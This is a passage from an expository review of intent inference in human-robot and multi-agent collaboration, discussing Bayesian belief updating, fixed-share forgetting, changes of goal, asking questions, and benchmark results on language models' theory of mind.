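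Noticing a misreading still takes time. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest time in which a robot in a bookshop could become 90 percent sure that its model of a pedestrian was wrong. With an even prior, this took 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where the person started. It took longest in cramped corners, where someone avoiding the shelves makes the same moves whatever their goal, and longer still if the robot began highly confident in its model. A robot that replans less often than this can't react in time, and it should keep more distance in tight spaces.

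### Learning what the list left out

A low β makes the planner cautious but doesn't help it work out what the partner is doing. Under the β = 0 hypothesis, the probability that the next step is north stays at 1/3 no matter how many steps north the planner has seen. A type that learns from the partner's actions can do better. For example, a type that counts the steps in each direction, starting each count at one, gives north a probability of 2/3 after three steps north and 0.85 after ten.

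Adding such a learner to the list also prevents some of the permanent failures that critical sets of types cause. However, the learner needs data, and a short task may end before it becomes useful. It predicts steps rather than destinations, so the planner still has to work out whether a robot that keeps flying north will end up at one of the buildings.

An agent trained on earlier partners doesn't have to learn about a new one from scratch. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that learns its list of partner types from recordings of play. A neural network compresses the recordings into points, an algorithm groups the points into types, and the agent learns a response to each type. TALENTS can handle a new partner only if that partner behaves much like those in the recordings. According to *Partner Capability Estimation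 for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, methods that select among types usually depend on designers to supply a policy for each one. The paper instead proposes learning a model of what an individual partner can do, which the agent can reuse in other tasks.

### Forgetting old evidence

Even with the right list of possible goals, the planner can be slow to recognise that its partner has changed goals. For example, if the partner takes ten steps towards A and then turns to B, ordinary updating needs about ten more steps to catch up. The sum posterior handles some partners that switch goals, but it can settle on the wrong belief when the partner never switches.

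TALENTS uses a method called fixed share. After each Bayesian update, it moves a small part of every type's probability into a pool and divides the pool equally:

new probability = (1 − α) × updated probability + α / K

Here K is the number of types. This amounts to assuming that the partner has a chance α of drawing a new type at random before each step. For the two robots at β = 1, the results are:

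| α | Belief in A after ten steps towards A | Steps towards B before the planner switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.999 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1 |

Even a little forgetting helps a lot, but too much makes the planner erratic. At β = 1, a partner that always wants A still takes 27 percent of its steps towards B. With α = 0.2, one such step can send the planner to the wrong building. With α = 0.05, it takes three in a row, and the chance that any given three steps all go towards B is only 2 percent.

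In one TALENTS experiment, the agent's partner was replaced halfway through a cooking game. A version of the agent without the fixed-share algorithm failed to adapt to the new partner and scored less in the second half. The TALENTS paper also claims that with an entirely new kind of partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest type it knows. This overstates the mathematical guarantee, which limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, not the points the team loses.

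### When people change their minds

Discarding old evidence at a fixed rate can also throw away facts that still matter. For example, a cook who switches from a smoothie to a parfait still needs the berries on the counter. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a robot that works out which past actions fit the new goal.

The robot tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. After each new action, it checks whether any subset still matches a known way of making a dish. If none does, it infers that the person has changed goals and drops earlier actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the rest and the latest action fit the same dish. Like the group's earlier cooking robot, it favours steps that many of the remaining dishes share and leaves the more revealing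 ones to the person.

Ghose and colleagues tested this in simulation with 30 recipes, running three trials for each of the 870 ordered pairs of dishes. A simulated person either kept one goal, changed goals once, or changed once and also made mistakes with 10 percent probability at each step. Without mistakes, a session took 28.7 steps on average. The main comparison was with a Bayesian method that allows for changing goals but relies on the latest action. Two other comparison methods, including the group's earlier method of steering people towards critical decision points, assumed a fixed goal.

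When people changed goals, the new robot identified the second goal sooner, guessed correctly more often and wasted fewer steps than all three alternatives, even when people made mistakes. When people kept one goal, the new robot and the Bayesian method both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the session. Choosing each action took 2 to 5 seconds.

In a demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot recognised the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, and fetched oatmeal. The Bayesian method didn't detect the switch until the final step.

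The robot can miss a change of goal while the old and new recipes share steps, but its help is probably still useful during those steps. A more serious limitation is that it needs a complete list of goals. The simulated people also changed goals only once and could not wait or repeat an action, so the study doesn't show how well the robot would handle a cook who hesitates between two dishes.

### Reacting quickly without overreacting

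Detecting a change quickly is useful only if the planner then acts better. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated two robot arms sharing a workspace. Partway through, one arm switched between helping, competing, blocking and barely moving. Their detector, UA-ToM, relies heavily on sudden errors in predicting the other arm's movements. It detected 86 percent of the switches within three control steps, or 150 milliseconds, while the slowest method detected 30 percent.

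A collision here means that the ends of the arms came within 10 centimetres of each other. The table gives averages per episode after the switch, and LIAM is an earlier network that infers intent:

| Method | Collisions, 200-step episodes | Collisions, 300-step episodes | Steps within 15 cm, 300-step episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 2.34 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| LIAM | 0.99 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| UA-ToM | 1.01 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
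| Told exactly when the switch happens | 1.07 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Naik and colleagues emphasise that, in the shorter episodes, detection cut collisions by an average of 52 percent across the methods. In the longer episodes, an arm that never reacted did about as well as one that knew exactly when the switch happened, and better than one using LIAM. They suggest that an abrupt change of strategy can itself move the arm through the danger zone, and that UA-ToM does better because it revises its belief gradually. This may explain why the detectors differ, but not why detection stopped helping in the longer episodes.

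How much evidence a planner needs before changing its plan depends on the harm from switching wrongly and the harm from failing to switch. If it can easily switch back, it can act on a weak signal and correct itself later. It should wait for several surprising actions from the other agent when switching is slow or dangerous, unless continuing with the current plan is more dangerous.

### Asking

One question can resolve what would otherwise take many observations, as BALI's results with recipes showed. For the two robots, knowing the partner's goal is worth 0.20 with an even prior, as in the earlier example of waiting. It is worth 0.27 when the planner gives A a probability of 2/3, the point at which the two buildings are equally good choices, and 0.04 when the probability is 0.95. The planner should ask when the value of knowing the goal exceeds the loss from interrupting its partner.

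The calculation fails when the planner is confidently wrong. After ten steps north, the planner in the charging station example is 99.9 percent sure of A, so it values a question at less than 0.001 and does not ask. A failed test or a low β should therefore prompt a question even when the planner is nearly certain. The question should be open, such as "Where are you going?" rather than "A or B?", so that the answer can add the charging station to the list of possible goals.

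Asking isn't always possible. Ghose and colleagues describe a mason who stops laying bricks when it rains and goes indoors to install drywall. The mason can't tell the robot about the change because there is loud machinery nearby and the mason is wearing hearing protection, so the robot has to notice that the mason is now reaching for drywall screws.

### Choices that work whatever the partner wants

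If the planner can neither trust its belief nor ask, it can choose a strategy that is acceptable whatever the other agent intends. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that a planner that keeps rejecting its types could adopt a maximin strategy, which makes the worst-case payoff as high as possible. In the two-robot example, always watching A guarantees a payoff of at least 0.4, and always watching B guarantees at least 0.2. Choosing between them by coin toss gives 0.6 on average, whichever building the partner watches. But if the partner is at B, the planner gets 0.4 less on average than it would by always watching A.

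Permanent caution can be expensive, so the planner may prefer to guard against every intention only until it has had time to learn which is right. Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with a simulated car turning left across the path of an oncoming car, which might go straight or turn. They calculated how long it could take, at worst, to become 90 percent sure of the other driver's goal, and had the car stay safe against both goals until then. The table compares this with constant caution and with committing after a third of a second. A negative gap means a collision:

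| Plan | Car's initial belief | Distance left to its goal | Smallest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against both goals throughout | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Commit after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Commit after the worst-case learning time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

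Waiting for the worst-case time kept the cars apart on average even when the initial belief was wrong, and brought the car closer to its goal than constant caution did. But the calculation assumes that the other driver has one of the two listed goals and never acts in a way that is very unlikely given that goal. A driver who pulls over to park could break both assumptions.

### A checklist for surprising behaviour

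When a partner does something unexpected, the planner can go through these checks in order:

1. If a wrong guess could do serious harm before the next observation, choose an option that is safe for every plausible intention, then continue with the checks.
2. If no listed goal predicts the recent actions well, lower confidence in all of them and look for a missing goal, with an open question if possible.
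3. If the older actions fit one listed goal and the recent ones fit another, assume the partner has changed goals and discount evidence that no longer applies.
4. If the leading goal keeps flipping back and forth, forget more slowly or demand more evidence before switching.
5. If several goals fit equally well and call for different choices, wait, ask, or keep the options open.
6. If the predictions are accurate but the results are poor, look for the fault in the planner's values or plans.

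## Testing the planner with people and with language models

An engineer can measure how much inferring intentions contributes by running the same planner with its belief fixed at the prior, with its own inferences, and with the true intentions supplied. In the earlier two-robot example at β = 1, watching one step gave the planner about a fifth of the benefit of knowing the partner's goal.

If the planner scores about the same with the true intentions as with a fixed belief, the task is a poor test, because no improvement in inference could help much. If it scores lower with its own inferences than with a fixed belief, the inferences are making its plans worse, which can happen when β is too high. A comparison with a different system, such as Qi and Zhu's recurrent network, can't reveal either problem. The score with the true intentions is not a strict upper limit, because the planner may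 still have a wrong model of how the partner pursues its goal, as Dann and colleagues suspected in their experiments.

### Unfamiliar partners and separate measures

An agent can do well with its training partners out of habit, so tests should include new partners. In a chapter of *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues also check whether an agent relies on what it has seen of its current partner. They switch the agent from one training partner to another halfway through a game of *Overcooked* and measure how far its score falls compared with keeping the same partner throughout. The score should fall little if the agent ignores its partner's behaviour.

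Each of the five agents trained with a different set of partners. The agent that lost the most from a swap, 32.8 points, also did best with strangers, while the agent that did worst with strangers gained 8.6 points from a swap. Across the five agents, the rank correlation between loss from a swap and performance with strangers was 0.7, but two random rankings of five agents would agree at least this closely about 12 percent of the time. A large loss shows that the agent relied on earlier behaviour, but not that it had worked out its partner's goal.

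Engineers should measure task results, the accuracy of the inferences and people's ratings separately, because each can change without the others. Most people in Fu and colleagues' study preferred the robot that guessed open-ended tasks, though they finished no faster with it. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched people's judgments well, but those people only watched the task. It also matters when the inferences are tested, because a planner that identifies its partner's goal only after the partner has reached it can still answer a question about that goal correctly, even though it was too late to help.

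### Perfect and imperfect inference with people

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran an online experiment comparing robots with different amounts of information, and analysed data from 196 people. Each participant moved a figure around a screen by clicking on one of five or six tasks. Either the person or the robot could do some tasks alone, but others needed both at once, and whoever arrived first had to wait. The aim was to finish as quickly as possible.

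Every robot computed the fastest way to share the remaining tasks, assuming the person would act optimally from then on. The fixed robot kept to its original plan unless it became unworkable. The reactive robot replanned once the person reached a task, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice directly. For the other half, it inferred the choice from the figure's movements, using Bayes' rule and a softmax model, and acted on the most likely task. The figure moved along a curve, so this robot's guess was wrong 27 percent of the time on average and 41 percent of the time in the hardest layout.

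| Comparison | Time saved per round | Gain in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot over fixed robot | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Perfect inference over reactive robot | 0.69 s | 1.44 |
| Bayesian inference over reactive robot | 0.47 s | 0.91 |

Bayesian inference gave about two-thirds of the benefit of perfect inference on both measures, despite its errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick replanning limits the harm from wrong assumptions about the person. Participants' preference for the predictive robots grew with experience. Their final rankings showed no significant difference between perfect and Bayesian inference.

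Another measure, the number of tasks the robot completed, was misleading. The robot with Bayesian inference completed 1.7 more of the 39 single-agent tasks than the robot with perfect inference, but its teams were slower. Liu and colleagues suspect that this robot sometimes misread the person and so took a different task.

The experiment used layouts chosen because the reactive and predictive robots were expected to perform differently in them, so the time savings may not apply to typical layouts. The clock also stopped while people chose a task. Participants could not steer the figure, so they could not hesitate, turn back or move in a way that made their goal clear.

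### Planning over a belief about a person

The robots in that experiment acted on a single guess. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, designed a planner that uses the whole belief about the person's intent and plans further ahead. The planner and a person share nine sub-tasks in a maze of 64 squares. A neural network takes as input both positions, a list of the finished sub-tasks, and the probability that the person is heading for each sub-task. The network learns in advance how valuable each move is, taking into account how the belief will change.

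The experiments had no human participants. A simulated person moved towards its goal fairly reliably, but half the time it chose its next sub-task at random. Each sub-task was worth 100 points and each step cost 2. The table shows average scores:

| Planner | No information about intent | Inferred intent | True intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans over its belief | 773.4 | 775.2 | 776.1 |
| Picks the move most likely to be right | 763.4 | 768.5 | 769.0 |
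| Averages over possible intentions, like QMDP | 754.8 | 764.5 | 769.2 |
| Treats the likeliest intention as certain | 754.5 | 763.1 | 768.7 |

The new planner scored higher with no information about the person's intent than the other planners did when given the true intent. Most of its advantage therefore came from better planning rather than better inference. Knowing the true intent raised its score by only 2.7 points, slightly more than the points deducted for one step. Inference raised the simpler planners' scores by 5 to 10 points.

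The new planner may already have had most of the information it needed from the person's position and the list of remaining sub-tasks. The simulated person also followed the same model of behaviour that the planner used for its inferences, so these scores don't show how well the planner would work with real people.

### Instructions that leave something out

A language model can list the possible goals, infer which one a person has, and make the plan. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this on a grid with coloured doors, keys and gems. A simulated person moves a few squares, then makes a request such as "Can you pass me the red key?" The helper has to work out which gem the person wants and what they need to reach it. In one scenario the person stops at a red door and asks for a red key, but a second red door blocks the way to the gem, so the helper should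 bring two keys.

Eight of the 20 scenarios had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones. Fifty-two students each completed ten scenarios. Three language models completed all 20 scenarios with each of two prompts. The basic prompt gave almost the same information as the students received, and the other added rules and seven worked examples of the reasoning.

| Helper | Right goal | Optimal actions | Optimal plan |
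|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 50% | 55.0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic prompt | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, worked examples | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B, basic prompt | 5% | 30.4% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, worked examples | 30% | 51.3% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | 86.2% | 71% |

With worked examples, GPT-4o did about as well as the students. Its small lead means little, since each scenario is worth five percentage points. With the basic prompt, which is the fairer comparison, it did much worse than the students, identifying the right goal in half of the scenarios but producing an optimal plan in only a quarter.

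Worked examples helped DeepSeek-R1 identify goals but did not improve its actions. In the scenario with two red doors, it fetched one key under both prompts and wrongly reported that walls blocked the way to the other, which was an error about the map rather than the person. The plan scores also partly measured thoroughness, because a complete plan had to include the person's next steps, which some students left out. All three models are now far behind the best available, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

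### Agents that must share what they know

*DialToM* (2026), using terms from Riemer and colleagues (2025), distinguishes a language model's literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from its functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that behaviour. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), gives the example of a game in which two players want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but did not take turns when it played.

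*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities with 300 tasks in a simulated house, nearly all involving two or three agents. Each agent cannot enter some rooms, can send only a few messages, and has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs on. At the end of each run, the researchers ask the agents what their partners know.

A coding agent wrote the tasks, using existing tasks as examples. Leading models had failed 80 percent of the examples for the standard set and 90 percent of those for the hard set. The researchers kept a new task only if agents could complete it when each agent had all the information.

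The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agents completed the task, and the percentage in which they answered the questions correctly:

| Model | Standard: task | Standard: questions | Hard: task | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
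| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

The last three models had some missing runs, which count as failures.

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three of its runs. This standard is strict, since even a model that succeeds 8 percent of the time would rarely succeed three times in a row. The gap is still large when single runs are averaged, as the models completed 5 percent of the hard tasks but answered the questions correctly 45 percent of the time.

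On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered questions correctly. Every model also answered questions about hard tasks better than questions about standard ones, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable as measures of understanding. The questions also come at the end, so a correct answer does not show that the agent knew what its partner needed in time to help.

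Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one case, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner could not enter.

### Scoring beliefs, plans and results separately

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo et al., October 2026) tested newer models on household and scheduling tasks. The models answered separate questions about what had happened, what each person had learned, what each person believed, and what to do. Each question was a fresh request, so a mistake in one answer could not cause a mistake in the next.

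Their paper illustrates the scheduling task with three people, A, B and C, who are all free at first at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B learns that 14:00 no longer works, C learns that 15:00 no longer works, and each tells only A. The earliest time that seems possible is therefore 16:00 to A, 15:00 to B and 14:00 to C. The actual test has five people, five meetings and 16 time slots, with a penalty for moving an existing commitment. The model must propose the workable schedule with the lowest penalty from each person's point of view.

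In the household task, the model coordinates people who have different information about where objects are. It can assign jobs, send messages and explore. The table shows percentages:

| Model | Household: beliefs correct | Household: tasks completed | Scheduling: beliefs correct | Scheduling: optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 52.0 |
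| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 | 55.0 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 92.5 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 81.0 |

The two belief columns are not comparable because the household score counts single facts, while a scheduling belief is correct only if all 80 calendar entries are right.

Claude recovered every belief about the calendars but found the best schedule only about two-thirds of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, found optimal plans far more often than it got every belief right, because a good plan can depend on only a few of the 80 entries. Similarly, Claude completed 95 percent of the household tasks although only 71 percent of its beliefs were correct. Gemini did well on every measure, so not all language models show a gap between inferring beliefs and using them.

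The three strongest models completed nearly all the household tasks in October, a much better result than those from May, but this doesn't show that newer models could complete EnactToM's hard tasks. In Yin and colleagues' test, a single model coordinates the work and reads the full history of events, whereas each agent in EnactToM starts with only its own information. Juneja and colleagues also deliberately wrote tasks that resembled earlier failures.

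### Why good inferences go unused

Telling a model what the other agents believe is one way to find out why it plans badly. If its plans improve, the model had either failed to infer those beliefs or failed to use them; otherwise, the bad plans have another cause.

On one set of 335 scheduling proposals, Claude found the optimal plan 232 times without help and 283 times when given the correct beliefs as structured data. Supplying the beliefs removed about half of its 103 failures. Claude could state such beliefs perfectly when asked separately, so it had apparently not made full use of them while planning.

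The other half of the failures must have a different cause. When Claude received the same beliefs as text, 259 plans were optimal, 43 were workable but had a higher cost than necessary, and 33 were unworkable. The 43 higher-cost plans respected everything the person knew, so Claude's mistake there was failing to minimise cost.

The scheduling test depends little on taking different points of view. Yin and colleagues calculate that giving everybody the plan that was best in the real world would have scored 96 percent, so a low score can reflect weak optimisation more than weak use of beliefs. In the 19 cases where the person's limited knowledge made a better plan seem possible, Gemini was right every time, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right 10 times.

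Smaller models had trouble organising the work. When given the correct beliefs, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right answer to 216 of 218 questions about where to fetch an object, but completed only 1 of 40 household tasks. In 35 of the 40, it never assigned anyone a job and mostly explored instead.

A further cause is bad timing. The two cooking agents that Goel and colleagues compared were almost equally good at identifying their partner's current skill, but one often carried on with a plan it had chosen before the partner switched. To test whether outdated plans were the problem, the researchers varied only when the agent replanned. The table shows results in an open kitchen with partners that preferred plating and washing:

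| When the agent interrupts its plan | Average score | Interruptions per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,190 | 0 |
| When the partner contradicts its belief | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
| When another language model recommends it | 1,480 | 119 |

All four versions received the same information about the partner. Replanning on a simple schedule helped almost as much as replanning after a contradiction, which suggests that outdated plans caused much of the poor performance here. However, scores varied widely between games.

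These controlled comparisons are better evidence about causes than EnactToM's audit, which describes what went wrong but doesn't test whether changing anything would let the agents succeed. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark based on failures of language-model teams, also cautions that some failures have nothing to do with modelling a partner and can come instead from the communication protocol, the tools or the system's design.

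### Agents that test their guesses

A language model can easily produce a plausible but wrong account of its partner. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, therefore built an agent that writes several hypotheses about each of the other agents and scores them by how well they predict behaviour. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, one hypothesis might be that the opponent always plays rock. Before each round, the language model makes a prediction from each of the leading hypotheses. After the round, the agent updates each score:

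new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a hypothesis's score reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. If several hypotheses reach 0.7, the agent uses the highest-scoring one, and if none does, it uses the newest. A hypothesis that starts at zero reaches 0.76 after four correct predictions in a row.

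Because recent results count most, the agent can quickly drop a hypothesis when its opponent changes strategy. But the rule gives low scores to accurate hypotheses about opponents who randomise. One wrong prediction lowers a perfect score of 1 to 0.4, and a hypothesis has to be right 85 percent of the time for its score to average 0.7. If an opponent plays rock 60 percent of the time, the hypothesis "usually plays rock" is true, but its score averages only 0.2 if the model always predicts rock. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because it compares how probable each hypothesis made the observed action.

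Cross and colleagues tested the agent, running on GPT-4, in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. It outscored all the baselines in every scenario of two-player rock-paper-scissors and of a cooking game. One baseline was essentially the same agent without the hypotheses, so this is good evidence that the hypotheses help. Without the scoring step, GPT-4 reasoned its way to the right hypothesis only some of the time.

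In Prisoner's Dilemma, the language-model agent scored highest in only 5 of 10 scenarios, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning did better overall. The language-model agent often identified its partner's strategy but wasted time crossing the map for resources when there were some nearby.

Goel and colleagues later compared this agent with their own, which uses a fixed list of skills and Bayes' rule instead of written hypotheses. When both ran on GPT-4o, their agent scored higher in eight of nine combinations of kitchen and partners. In the open kitchen with partners that preferred plating and washing, it scored 1,533 and the other agent scored 608. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 did not consistently improve their agent, and agents trained by reinforcement learning still beat it in most combinations. Because its list of skills is fixed, their agent also can't describe a strategy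 its designers left out, which is possible with written hypotheses.

Prediction scores could also help engineers monitor teams of language models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes that each agent write a one-sentence forecast of what every other agent will do, which engineers can then compare with what happens. In its example, an inventory agent wrongly expects the pricing agent to cut prices. These comparisons would show where agents misread each other, but engineers would still have to check separately whether agents with accurate forecasts act on them.
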